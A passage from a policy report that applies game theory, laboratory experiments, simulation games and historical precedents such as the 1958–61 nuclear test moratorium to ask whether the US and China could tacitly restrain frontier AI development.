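| It pauses, the rival breaks out | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

The countries agree on a level of monitoring, m, which is the average number of findings per month that a secret programme would produce. Every finding is true and public. The chance of at least one within a response window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). If a finding comes in time, the other country restarts and both get the racing payoff of 1.0. Otherwise, the breakout succeeds. Complying is at least as good as cheating when

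3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5

This simplifies to mw ≥ ln(2.2/1.5), so m must be at least 0.383/w. With a 12-month window, that is 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months on average. At that rate, inspectors would catch only 32% of breakouts in time. That is enough to make attempting one unattractive, though the other 68% would still succeed if anyone tried. In the repeated game, 68% was also the point beyond which patience could not help.

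Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27m. A mutual pause is worth only 1.5 more to each country than a mutual race, so neither will accept an m above 1.5/27, or 0.056. Monitoring that both accept can deter a breakout only while the window is at least 0.383/0.056, about 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to that length in month 18.9. After that, enough monitoring to deter a breakout would lower each country's payoff by more than the pause adds.

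Gan varies several of the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never begins |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| The leader would win 55% of control in an open race | 10.8 |
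| The countries are level, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| The follower has the leader's computing power and relies on its own research | Never begins |

None of these dates is a forecast. Gan says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, and calls the other national values illustrative too. The leader's breakout is also assumed, since the main example gives the follower 12 months to respond to one. The more general result is that a pause can become harder to sustain even when neither country has cheated and the visible gap is constant.

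The model's assumption that a follower wins the strategic contest by overtaking the frozen leader is especially doubtful. In the same example, a leader that waited out the whole 36-month pause would still reach the final milestone first, in month 39.6, so a breakout is worth 3.2 only if the follower can exploit a temporary lead.

Greater fear of catastrophe made pausing more attractive in Roussel and colleagues' model, but in this one it can also weaken the threat that deters a breakout. The payoffs here assume a 40% risk from a mutual race, although the scenario behind them implies 80%. At 80%, the leader would at first prefer to keep waiting after discovering a breakout, because joining the race would be too dangerous. Its threat to restart becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, and cooperation holds only from then until month 10.4.

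### Rivals with only their own intelligence

Gan models an agreement with shared monitoring, not tacit coordination. Without an agreement, there are no joint monitoring costs that either country could refuse to pay, so the upper limit on m disappears. The lower limit remains, and each country has to reach it using its own satellites, spies and study of published models.

Under the deterrence condition, the average time to discover a secret programme can be at most about 2.6 times the response window. In Gan's example, this limit is 31 months at the start of the pause, 22 after a year and 15 after two years. Intelligence services that needed 24 months on average could deter a breakout until about month 10, and services that needed 36 could never deter one. If leaders acted on only half of the findings, the services would have to discover programmes twice as fast.

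Restraint in Gan's game requires at least a 32% chance of catching a breakout in time, however patient the states are. In the repeated game, patient states could hold back with a 25% chance of detection per round. The requirement is stricter in Gan's game because an undetected breakout is final, whereas a state that escaped detection in the repeated game gained one good round and then faced the same risk again.

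Intelligence findings also differ from the inspectors' findings in the model, which are public and always true. An American president might learn of a secret Chinese training programme from a source that must stay secret. If the United States then resumed work, Chinese leaders who knew of no such programme, or who denied it, could claim that the United States had broken out first.

*Efficient Collusion with Private Monitoring* (Kosenok, 2005) shows that full collusion between two companies is possible even when each sees only its own imperfect signal of the other's output. The result holds only if the signal varies within a narrow enough range. AI probably does not meet this condition, because a sudden improvement in a rival's model could come from a secret training run, a better algorithm, distillation (training on a stronger model's outputs) or a test that suits the new model unusually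 well.

A tacit understanding would also lack other parts of Gan's agreement. The countries could not verify each other's safety research, and in the example verified safety research extends cooperation by more than six months. The pause would also lack a scheduled end date, and in the model that date limits how long a secret programme can run unopposed.

### Making unilateral restraint believable

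One country usually has to hold back first. In Gan's scenario, the leader could pause for up to 12 months before the follower overtook it. If both countries continued safety research, such a pause would cut the risk of a global catastrophe from 80% to 29%, compared with 27% for a 12-month mutual pause. These figures assume that whichever country finishes first ends the danger from the other. If it doesn't, the risk after the leader's pause is still 94%.

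Rules that slow only the leader can be harmful. In the same scenario, a monthly limit on the leader's risk raises the global risk from 80% to 97%, because it slows the leader late in the process and the follower catches up when the systems are most dangerous. A country considering such a rule therefore has a strong reason to persuade its rival to do the same.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use overwhelming AI power to destroy them as independent states. The paper does not cover commitments not to build such AI, but much of its reasoning applies to them too, because in both cases a rival has to judge whether a country will keep its promise when tempted to break it.

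They distinguish four kinds of costly signal:

| Signal | When the state pays | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks the promise | A public pledge | Voters may not punish a broken promise to an adversary |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | The immediate expense of mobilising troops | An aggressive state would pay it too |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a foreign base | An aggressive state would pay it too |
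| Reducible cost | Now, with a refund if it keeps the promise | Assets held by a third party | The sum may be small compared with the gains from betrayal |

A signal shows that a state is peaceful only if an aggressive state would refuse to send it. Losses that a state bears whether or not it keeps its promise do not show this, because an aggressive state would accept them too. It has even more reason than a peaceful state to calm its rivals, since it would avoid a war and also gain the chance to dominate them later. A signal can restrain an aggressive state only if the state would lose more by breaking its promise than it could gain, and those gains might be enormous.

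Patell and Guest also point to two changes that could lead a state to break its promise. It may become so powerful that it no longer cares about penalties that once seemed severe, and its leaders or their aims may change. The strongest remedy would be to make the forbidden act impossible, for instance with AI systems that reliably refuse to help with it. Nobody yet knows how to build such systems dependably, or how to prove to a foreign government that there are no other systems that would help.

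Reassuring the rival is easier if it is unsure whether decisive AI power is possible, or expects any American lead to be temporary. The promise then has to reduce the rival's fear but not remove it, and may need to last only a few years.

One of their more speculative ideas seems especially suited to a pause in development. A country could keep many of its AI chips in a place it does not control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the country broke its promise. In Gan's terms, this would slow the growth of the computing power available for a secret breakout and so lengthen the rival's response window.

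Domestic law can also bind a government, so regulation could make tacit restraint more credible. A law that is hard to repeal makes a pause more believable but slows the response if the rival resumes work. In Gan's example, a two-month delay in restarting ends cooperation eight months earlier. A law that suspended itself when the rival resumed work would avoid much of this delay, if legislators could define what counted as resuming.

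### Restraint under threat of sabotage

A state may also hold back because it expects an attack if it doesn't. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think relations between the great powers are moving towards this kind of restraint. Like Katzke and Futerman, they see a superintelligence project as a threat to other states whether or not its makers keep control of it. They expect those states to disable such a project before it is finished, and they call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

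According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, the methods range from covert sabotage and cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang present as a last resort. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that the threat alone might make countries police themselves. Outsiders would then see neither sabotage nor a superintelligence project, and could easily mistake the result for tacit coordination.

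Suppose, using Gan's payoffs, that a breakout yields 3.2 if it succeeds and 1.0 if sabotage wrecks it. A state that would get 2.5 by holding back will do so if the threatened sabotage is at least 32% likely to succeed. If retaliation would leave the state with −1.0 instead of 1.0, a 17% chance is enough. Harsher threats can deter at a lower probability, but a nuclear-armed rival may find them harder to believe.

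*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* cites precedents for sabotage: American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, American cyber sabotage in North Korea and the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear weapons work. In each case, the target was either much weaker than the saboteur or already at war with it. The United States and China are not at war, neither is much weaker than the other, and each could retaliate against the other's AI industry.

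The standoff is stable only if both sides can see and sabotage each other's projects. A state that fears sabotage has good reason to take away both abilities by hiding its data centres, disconnecting them from outside networks and guarding them more closely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that AI-driven surveillance could make covert sabotage increasingly difficult. If projects also became resistant to cyberattack, the only remaining threat would be missiles, a situation they consider dangerously unstable.

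The threat also has to be believable. Fearon's argument suggests it may not be, because a state still protected by its nuclear weapons has less reason to risk war over a rival's data centre. But Miles Brundage warns, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, that a state may feel compelled to strike first if it believes a rival is about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent. Sarah Kreps expects the greatest danger before the decisive technology arrives, while governments are still guessing at each other's progress. MAIM would have to work during that same period, and an attack based on a wrong guess could start the conflict it was supposed to prevent.

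Deterrence also depends on reassurance. Patell and Guest, following Schelling, note that a threat has to come with a believable promise to leave the other side alone if it complies. Deniable sabotage makes this promise hard to believe, because engineers whose training run failed might not know whether a rival had interfered or their own software was at fault. If leaders blamed sabotage for every failure, they would conclude that holding back had brought them no protection.

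## Experiments, simulation games and surveys

In theory, patient rivals can restrain each other for as long as the game lasts, but they can also race in every round. Laboratory experiments show whether people tend to choose restraint or racing. The participants play for a few dollars, so the results are better evidence about how people reason than about how governments act.

### Forgiving a rival's mistakes

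A rival's hostile move may be an accident. To study this, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, had 384 people at a Harvard laboratory play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in pairs. In each round, a player could give up 2 points to give the partner a larger benefit (3, 4, 5 or 8 points, depending on the group) or do nothing. After each round, the game had a 7/8 chance of continuing.

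In most groups, a computer reversed one choice in eight at random. Players saw what their partner had done but not what the partner had meant to do. Even if both players always meant to cooperate, at least one would appear to defect in 23% of rounds.

When the benefit was only 3 points, the only equilibrium was never to cooperate, and people cooperated 32% of the time. With larger benefits, cooperation could in theory sustain itself, and they did so 49–61% of the time. Players were slow to punish. In these groups they cooperated 63–77% of the time right after a partner's first defection, compared with 13–42% in similar games without errors. But once cooperation broke down, they returned to it in only 18–33% of the rounds that followed.

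Occasional errors did little to reduce cooperation. When cooperating brought the largest benefit, people cooperated 78% of the time without errors, 82% when the computer reversed one choice in 16, and 59% when it reversed one in eight. FORRT's entry on *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* in an online atlas of replications lists one attempt to repeat the experiment, and it succeeded.

Such patience is encouraging for tacit coordination, because rivals who punished every suspicious sign would soon be racing. But participants in the laboratory lost only a few points if they were wrong about a partner. A government that waited for a second sign of a breakout might find that its rival already had a decisive lead.

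Knowing a rival's intentions would make cooperation easier. In a follow-up experiment by Rand and Fudenberg, players who could see what their partners had meant to do cooperated about as much as players in games without errors. The Chinese government would need similar insight to interpret an American company's large training run.

### When the signals are vague

Aoyagi and Fréchette (2009), in *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy*, gave players only a rough clue to their partner's choice. Pairs of students at Ohio State University each chose a low or high output. They got 25 points each if both chose low and 16 each if both chose high. If they differed, the one who chose high got 28 and the other got 15. Both then saw a noisy number that averaged 20 if both had chosen low, 18 if one had and 16 if neither had. Each game had a 10% chance of ending after every round.

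In the table, 0% means that players earned no more than if both always chose high, and 100% means that they earned as much as if both always chose low. The noise figures are standard deviations.

| What players could observe | Share of the gains achieved | Most that theory allows |
|---|---|---|
| The partner's exact choice | 85% | 100% |
| A signal with noise of 1.4 | 77% | 95% |
| A signal with noise of 5.7 | 70% | 49% |
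| A signal with noise of 14.1 | 47% | 0% |
| Exact choices, but a new partner every round | 42% | 0% |
| Nothing | 27% | 0% |

A single defection lowered the signal by only 2 on average, so when the noise was 5.7, players could seldom be sure whether someone had defected. They still achieved 70% of the possible gains. But when the noise was 14.1, they did not do significantly better than people who met a new partner every round. Repeated contact helped little when players learned almost nothing from it, which supports treating mutual observation as a condition of tacit coordination.

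The 42% for people with changing partners shows that many players held back even though they could not reward or punish anyone later. Some of the restraint measured in the longer games probably had the same source and did not depend on the partner's conduct.

Experience also mattered. Payoffs started at almost the same level in every group, then rose in the groups where theory allowed cooperation and fell in the others. By the last game, 85% of players in the first three groups of the table opened by holding back, compared with 41% in the others. The students could learn by playing several games with different partners, but the US and Chinese governments have no such chance to practise.

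Intelligence services face a further difficulty because each sees different evidence. In *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2019) tested this by giving each player a separate noisy signal. Players still sustained cooperation, using more complex and more lenient strategies than when they could see each other's choices exactly.

### Two states, many laboratories

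So far every game has had two players. In *Two are Few and Four are Many*, Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2001) varied the number of firms in a simulated market where each firm chose how much to produce and a larger total meant a lower price. Firms collude in such a market by producing less than the equilibrium amount to keep the price up. They found some collusion with two firms, while three tended to produce at the equilibrium level and four or five never colluded.

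When Oechssler, Roomets and Roth ran similar markets for 1,200 periods, pairs became increasingly collusive, but no four-firm market became permanently collusive. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* summarises other studies that also found that collusion declines as the number of firms grows. One exception is that when the participants were managers who could not communicate, two-firm markets were not significantly more collusive than three-firm markets.

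Whether these results favour restraint in AI depends on who the players are. There are two governments but at least nine prominent developers, five American and four Chinese. The largest of Huck and colleagues' markets had five firms, as many as there are American developers alone. Tacit coordination looks unlikely if each company decides its own pace, but the number of players falls to two if each government can control its own companies. Domestic regulation may therefore make tacit coordination between the two countries possible.

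The market comparison is rough, because a firm that overproduces takes some profit from the others, whereas one AI company that stopped holding back could remove everyone else's reason to wait. But if only two or three companies can reach the frontier, counting nine overstates the difficulty of coordinating.

### An AI race in the laboratory

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had participants make repeated choices in a game explicitly presented as an AI race. Two developers chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step per round, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Choosing Unsafe more often increased a developer's risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A race lasted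 at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one.

Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was higher, and that attitudes to risk would help explain their choices. The data supported neither prediction. People chose Unsafe about as often when the risk could reach 90% as when it could reach 60%.

The clearest other pattern among the 338 participants was that they followed their opponents. If a participant was level with the opponent and had just chosen Safe, an Unsafe move by the opponent raised the odds of an Unsafe reply by 80–90%.

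The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After both players had chosen Safe, those who were further ahead were less likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among participants who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimated effect is reversed, with those further ahead taking more risks.

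Tacit coordination requires rivals to follow each other's conduct, but in this experiment doing so also spread risky behaviour. A setback hurt only the person who had taken the risk, so the experiment left out a major reason for mutual restraint, the fear of a shared catastrophe.

### Simulated governments and companies

*Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing game in which teams compete to build AI that would transform society as deeply as farming or the steam engine did. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) analysed 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Two teams usually represented the American and Chinese governments, and two represented companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. In each turn, the teams chose their policies and research projects at the same time and could keep them secret. A roll of the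 dice decided whether a finished system was safe.

The players came from universities, think tanks, training courses and, in four games, AI companies. In at least ten games, most players worked in AI development or governance. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common. Britain hosted 21 games and the United States seven. None of the in-person games took place in China.

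| What happened | How often, as the facilitators recall |
|---|---|
| Companies raced when all research was public | Almost always |
| Governments raced through companies | In most games |
| Governments competed directly, often after nationalising companies | In a large minority |
| The runner-up attacked to stop the leader | In quite a few games |
| Teams agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly | In a few games, and defections were common |
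| A team delayed releasing the most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns | Never |

These are the impressions of three facilitators who had helped design the game and who decided the results of many moves. They had filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games.

In the simulation games, governments used companies as proxies by funding them, buying their services or forming partnerships with them. The Chinese government and company teams effectively acted as one. American companies often wanted something in return for cooperating, such as favourable regulation, and were more likely to act without their government's knowledge. This fits the concern about the number of actors, but the players were mostly Western, so the results reflect how they imagined the two countries.

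The game's design also encouraged racing. Under its rules, companies would pull ahead unless governments acted early, and players had little time to punish a betrayal as the session neared its end. The absence of delays is still striking, since many players knew about AI safety and the facilitators explicitly offered the option to delay in almost every game. The few cases of restraint between states came from negotiated agreements, so the games provide little evidence of tacit coordination.

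*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 AI models 1,535 invented scenarios posing similar dilemmas, including military escalation and election manipulation. In 39% of cases overall, the models failed to choose the action with the best combined result for both sides. They chose it in 47% of prisoner's dilemmas and 57% of stag hunts. In the prisoner's dilemmas, the rate ranged from 2% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 98% for Claude 4.5 Opus. The benchmark measures how AI models answer written dilemmas, not how governments act, though it would have some bearing on governments if officials relied on such models for advice.

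### Asking people about slowing down

Opinion polls suggest that many people would accept slower development. Roussel and colleagues cite one in which about 60% supported the six-month pause proposed by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 61% of Americans thought that AI posed risks to humanity. Neither figure measures how many people would still want their country to slow down if its rival did not.

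Survey questions can blur this distinction. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) measured support for banning advanced AI by averaging the answers to three questions. One was about banning AI smarter than humans and did not mention other countries, while another was about a global ban on data centres large enough to train such AI. Someone who would accept a ban only if it applied everywhere might answer these two questions very differently, and the average would hide that.

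A survey experiment could directly measure how much Americans' support for pausing AI development depends on whether China would pause too. Researchers might tell half of an American sample that China would also pause and the other half that it would not. If, to use invented figures, 60% of the first group and 35% of the second supported an American pause, support would be 25 percentage points higher among those told that China would pause. A real result would still measure only public opinion, which may have little influence on officials in either country.

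The people who run AI companies are closer to the decisions that matter. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) reports that at the World Economic Forum in 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured a slower pace but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. Their answers fit both a trust dilemma and a prisoner's dilemma, because mutual restraint is better than a mutual race in either game. To distinguish the two games, an interviewer would have to ask what each executive would do if every rival had already slowed down.

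The same paper proposes surveying AI experts in the United States and China about the risks they see and the best ways to address them. That could reveal common ground, but shared fears may not lead to restraint. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States and China, about military uses of AI. Contrary to the researchers' expectation, people who saw greater risks in AI tended to support its military use more.

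## Past cases in which rivals held back without a treaty

From November 1958 to August 1961, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain detected no nuclear tests by one another, although no treaty banned testing. This is probably the closest past case to tacit coordination between great powers, but much of the restraint rested on public statements, as it did in several other well-known cases.

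### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958–1961

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). Radioactive fallout had turned much of the world's public against testing. At the end of March 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it was stopping its tests. President Eisenhower was also interested in a halt, but the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission opposed one.

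In the summer of 1958, Soviet and Western scientists met in Geneva to work out whether a test ban could be monitored. They concluded that 170 control posts could detect atmospheric tests as small as one kiloton and 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons. The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to stop US testing for a year from the start of talks, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing (*Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts Proposing Negotiations*, 1958). The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union then each carried out a last round of tests before stopping.

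The moratorium almost failed in its first week. The United States stopped testing when talks began on 31 October, leaving a series of tests unfinished, but the Soviet Union went on testing. Eisenhower said in his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958) that the Soviet tests released the United States from its offer to suspend testing, but he kept the suspension in place "for the time being". The known Soviet tests ended that month. Participants in laboratory games also often forgave a partner's first defection.

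The restraint became more tacit with time. In August 1959 the Soviet government promised not to resume nuclear testing unless the Western powers did, according to *ATOM TESTS*, a press report in Papers Past. The American commitment lapsed. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Meeting* records that Secretary of State Christian Herter wanted to extend the halt privately, week by week, while publicly reserving the right to test. Eisenhower's *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959) declared the United States free to resume testing from the end of December and promised only to announce any resumption in advance. The United States then held back for another 20 months. France tested its first nuclear weapon in 1960, and neither superpower resumed testing in response.

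The United States clearly could have tested during the moratorium, since no law or shortage prevented it and the Pentagon kept pressing to resume. Detection of secret tests was only partly reliable. *Letter from Fisk to McCloy, March 21* describes the American system, which used acoustic, seismic, electromagnetic and radioactivity detectors. But in July 1961 a panel of scientists told President Kennedy that they did not know whether the Soviet Union had tested secretly. Small underground explosions would very likely escape detection, according to the Office of the Historian's *Report of the Ad Hoc Panel on Nuclear Testing*.

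The same panel said the United States could accept this uncertainty because the Soviet Union would need at least three or four years of extensive secret testing to gain technological superiority. It also said that no American test was so urgent that a reasonable delay would be critical.

The Soviet Union announced on 30 August 1961 that it would resume nuclear testing. By 5 September it had carried out three tests, and Kennedy ordered underground testing that day, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. American restraint had therefore depended on Soviet restraint. It is less clear whether Soviet restraint had depended on American restraint, because the United States and Britain had not resumed testing when the Soviet Union did. The Soviet announcement cited the crisis over Germany and Berlin, which the American Presidency Project's *White House Statement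 on Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Weapons Tests* (1961) called a pretext. Burr and Montford add that Khrushchev was under pressure from his military.

The speed of the Soviet tests suggests that preparations had begun while the moratorium still held. In that sense the Soviet resumption was a breakout, but the United States had time to respond. It began underground tests in mid-September 1961 and atmospheric tests the following spring. The two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

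In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but left underground testing legal. The United States had treated eight to ten inspections a year as enough to deter cheating, and Kennedy would have considered as few as five, but Khrushchev offered two or three. He later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position", which is the risk that Coe and Vaynman think makes arms control so rare. The two sides could agree only on limits that each could check from outside, and underground tests became routine.

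### The tactical nuclear cuts of 1991

On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and take tactical nuclear weapons off its surface ships and attack submarines. Mikhail Gorbachev responded on 5 October by announcing similar Soviet cuts. These reciprocal cuts rested on detailed public promises, without a treaty or provision for inspections.

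The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-92 are weak evidence that one rival's restraint depends on the other's. Sokov and Potter write in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92* that Moscow's main concern, as the Soviet Union broke up, was control over its tactical nuclear weapons in Central Asia and the Caucasus, and that Washington's reasons were much the same. A government that fears losing control of its warheads has good reason to bring them home whatever its rival does. Bush's offer probably made the Soviet withdrawal easier to defend domestically, but Moscow might have withdrawn the weapons anyway.

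The United States kept the option of reversing course by storing some warheads for sea-launched cruise missiles, which it did not decide to retire until 2010. Other countries could see ships and bases, but without inspections they could not count the warheads a rival had in storage.

### The pause on recombinant DNA, 1974–1975

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to combine genes from different species. Some feared they might accidentally make a harmless gut bacterium dangerous. In July 1974, a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to pause some of these experiments. Time's *DOOMSDAY* reported that the pause covered work with animal tumour viruses and work that made bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs.

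Scientists protested, but the pause was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. It held despite commercial interest, including Stanford University's application in November 1974 for a patent on the basic technique. In February 1975, a conference at Asilomar in California recommended that research continue under strict rules.

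Officials were involved before the pause ended. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) set up an advisory committee in October 1974, which met directly after the Asilomar conference, according to another National Library of Medicine document. In July 1976, the NIH issued guidelines that matched each kind of experiment to a level of containment. At the strictest physical level, laboratories needed airlocks, protective clothing and showers on exit. Some experiments also required bacteria so weakened that only one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

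Legislators proposed several laws, but none passed. The guidelines had force mainly because the NIH funded most of the research and could withhold its money. So the pause began as a public request and was replaced by a form of state oversight. The pause had few features of tacit coordination. The scientists were competing for discoveries, not survival, and nobody is known to have broken the pause, so there is no evidence of how the others would have reacted to a violation.

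The claim that everyone complied can apply only to open science. Scientists who wanted credit for an experiment had to publish it, which would have revealed that they had not complied, but a secret military laboratory did not need to publish its work.

### Pledges on anti-satellite tests since 2022

China, India, Russia and the United States have all destroyed satellites with missiles launched from the earth's surface. The debris threatens every country's satellites. China's 2007 test produced more than 3,500 trackable pieces, and over 2,500 were still in orbit 18 years later, according to the Secure World Foundation's *Focus Issue*. No international law specifically forbids such tests, but in 2022 the United States became the first country to pledge not to conduct them (Carnegie Endowment, 2022).

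By 2025, 37 other countries had made the same pledge, though most had never demonstrated an anti-satellite capability. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly supported the moratorium by 155 votes to 9, with 9 abstentions. SpaceNews reported that China and Russia voted against it and India abstained. Of the four countries that had demonstrated the capability, only the United States supported the moratorium when the Secure World Foundation published *Direct Ascent Antisatellite Missile Tests*.

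The American pledge also made public a policy that had been implicit since 2008, according to SatNews' *Secure World Foundation Applauds U.S. Government Policy Regarding ASAT Testing* (2022). The United States seems to have held back during those 14 years out of self-interest rather than tacit coordination, since it responded to tests by India in 2019 and Russia in 2021 with a pledge instead of a test of its own. The country relies heavily on satellites, and debris from its own test could damage them even if every rival had tested first.

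The pledge is also narrow. A country can keep the missiles and test them without destroying anything, so it gives up little by making the pledge, and compliance is easy to check.

### Two treaties for comparison

The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that a promise can do little to restrain a state when nobody can check whether it is kept. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspection system, in 1972 and ratified it in 1975. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Soviet government was beginning a massive expansion of its programme as it signed. In *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2014), the arms-control scholar Milton Leitenberg described 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities. Some belonged to Biopreparat,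 a nominally civilian organisation.

The Soviet Union kept concealing its biological weapons programme even after a leading scientist defected to Britain in 1989 and began revealing its details, as the History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* recounts. Boris Yeltsin told Western leaders about the programme in 1992 and banned it. The disguise worked because the same laboratories can make vaccines and weapons. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Russia Biological Overview* says this overlap still makes Russian compliance hard to judge.

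Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to build them and accepted inspections in return for civilian nuclear technology from the nuclear powers. In 1963 Kennedy had feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the weapons in the 1970s. *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary paper by Stafford and Trager (2022), says that about 40 countries could now develop them and only nine have. It credits civilian assistance with helping to persuade Egypt and Ukraine, but acknowledges that American protection of allies also kept the number down.

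Their model, which they apply to AI, explains why a leader might share technology with a follower in exchange for restraint. Cash would not work as well. A leader paying in instalments would stop once the follower was too far behind to threaten it, and a follower paid all at once could take the money and keep racing. Sharing technology keeps the follower close enough to resume the race, so the leader has a continuing reason to keep the bargain. Under some conditions, the bargain holds only if the gap is neither too large nor too small, because a distant follower cannot compel the leader to make a deal and a close one may prefer to compete.

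In the model, such a bargain can survive imperfect monitoring, but it would be very hard to reach without talks because the two sides have to agree on what the leader will share and what the follower will leave alone.

### How the cases compare

The table applies the four tests for tacit coordination to each case.

| Case | Form of restraint | Did less than it could? | Free of law and shortage? | Depended on the rival? | Could the rival see? | Outcome |
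|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | Announced; largely tacit on the American side from 1960 | Yes | Yes | US yes, Soviet Union unclear | Atmospheric tests yes, small underground tests no | Soviet Union resumed, then the US |
| Tactical nuclear cuts, 1991 | Announced | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | Partly | US retired its last stored naval warheads after 2010 |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Publicly requested, then state oversight | Yes | Yes, until the guidelines | Unknown | Published work only | Guidelines replaced the pause |
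| Anti-satellite tests, since 2022 | Announced | US yes, most others no | Yes | No | Yes | Pledges continue; China and Russia opposed the UN resolution |
| Soviet biological weapons, 1972–92 | Explicit agreement | No | No, a treaty applied | No restraint to test | Barely | Yeltsin disclosed the programme |
| Nuclear non-proliferation, since 1968 | Explicit agreement with inspections | Many countries did | No, a treaty applied | Partly | Yes, through inspections | Nine nuclear-armed countries |

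Only the last 20 months of the nuclear moratorium come close to passing all four tests, and even then the Soviet Union had made a public promise and the two sides were negotiating.

### Which conditions hold for frontier AI

Atmospheric nuclear tests spread radioactive material that other countries could detect. Training an AI model leaves no such evidence, although outsiders can see large data centres and much of the spending on them. Public releases are easy to see, so a tacit limit on releases would be easier to keep than one on training. But it might move development out of sight, as the 1963 treaty moved nuclear tests underground, because companies could go on improving models that they used only internally.

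Three governments kept the nuclear moratorium, and each controlled all of its own country's tests. The pause in biology involved many more people, but most American researchers depended on one funder. Frontier AI involves more developers than governments, and Washington cannot stop privately funded American developers just by withholding grants.

**Low military value.** This condition needs some qualification, because the American Joint Chiefs of Staff considered nuclear testing central to national security. The moratorium was tolerable because the next few tests mattered less than the weapons each country already had. Stafford and Trager argue that once a country can largely destroy its adversary, it gains little from being able to do it twice. AI is different because each improvement can be useful immediately, in anything from defence to marking homework, and a later breakthrough might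 bring a much larger advantage. The condition therefore fits AI in general badly, but it might fit a narrow category of model that is dangerous to everyone and earns little money, much as the anti-satellite pledge covers only tests that create debris.

**A recoverable lead.** The United States could tolerate some undetected Soviet testing because the Soviet Union would have needed years to achieve superiority. Patience like Eisenhower's in November 1958 would be much riskier if a state had 12 months or less to respond, as in Gan's illustrative model. If AI leads are temporary, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect, AI would meet this condition better than it meets the other three.

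### The problem of choosing successes

Historians remember the nuclear moratorium and the Asilomar conference because people held back. Nobody keeps a list of the times when rivals could have shown restraint and didn't, so a few famous cases are weak evidence of how often restraint works. They may also make the conditions that favoured restraint look more powerful than they are.

Having few rivals who could detect each other's nuclear tests may have made restraint possible, but it was not enough to start it. From 1953 to 1958, the same three governments were testing in the atmosphere, where any violation of an understanding would have been visible, yet they carried out 231 tests. The two superpowers tested intensively again in 1961 and 1962. Public anger about fallout and a Soviet announcement that embarrassed Washington helped start the restraint of 1958.

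A better study would list all the technologies that rivals had reason to limit, then count how many they did limit and record the conditions. It would still miss some cases, because tacit restraint leaves fewer records than a treaty or a presidential statement. If two governments quietly avoided a weapon and never discussed it, historians might assume that neither had wanted it.

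## How fast the two countries' programmes have moved

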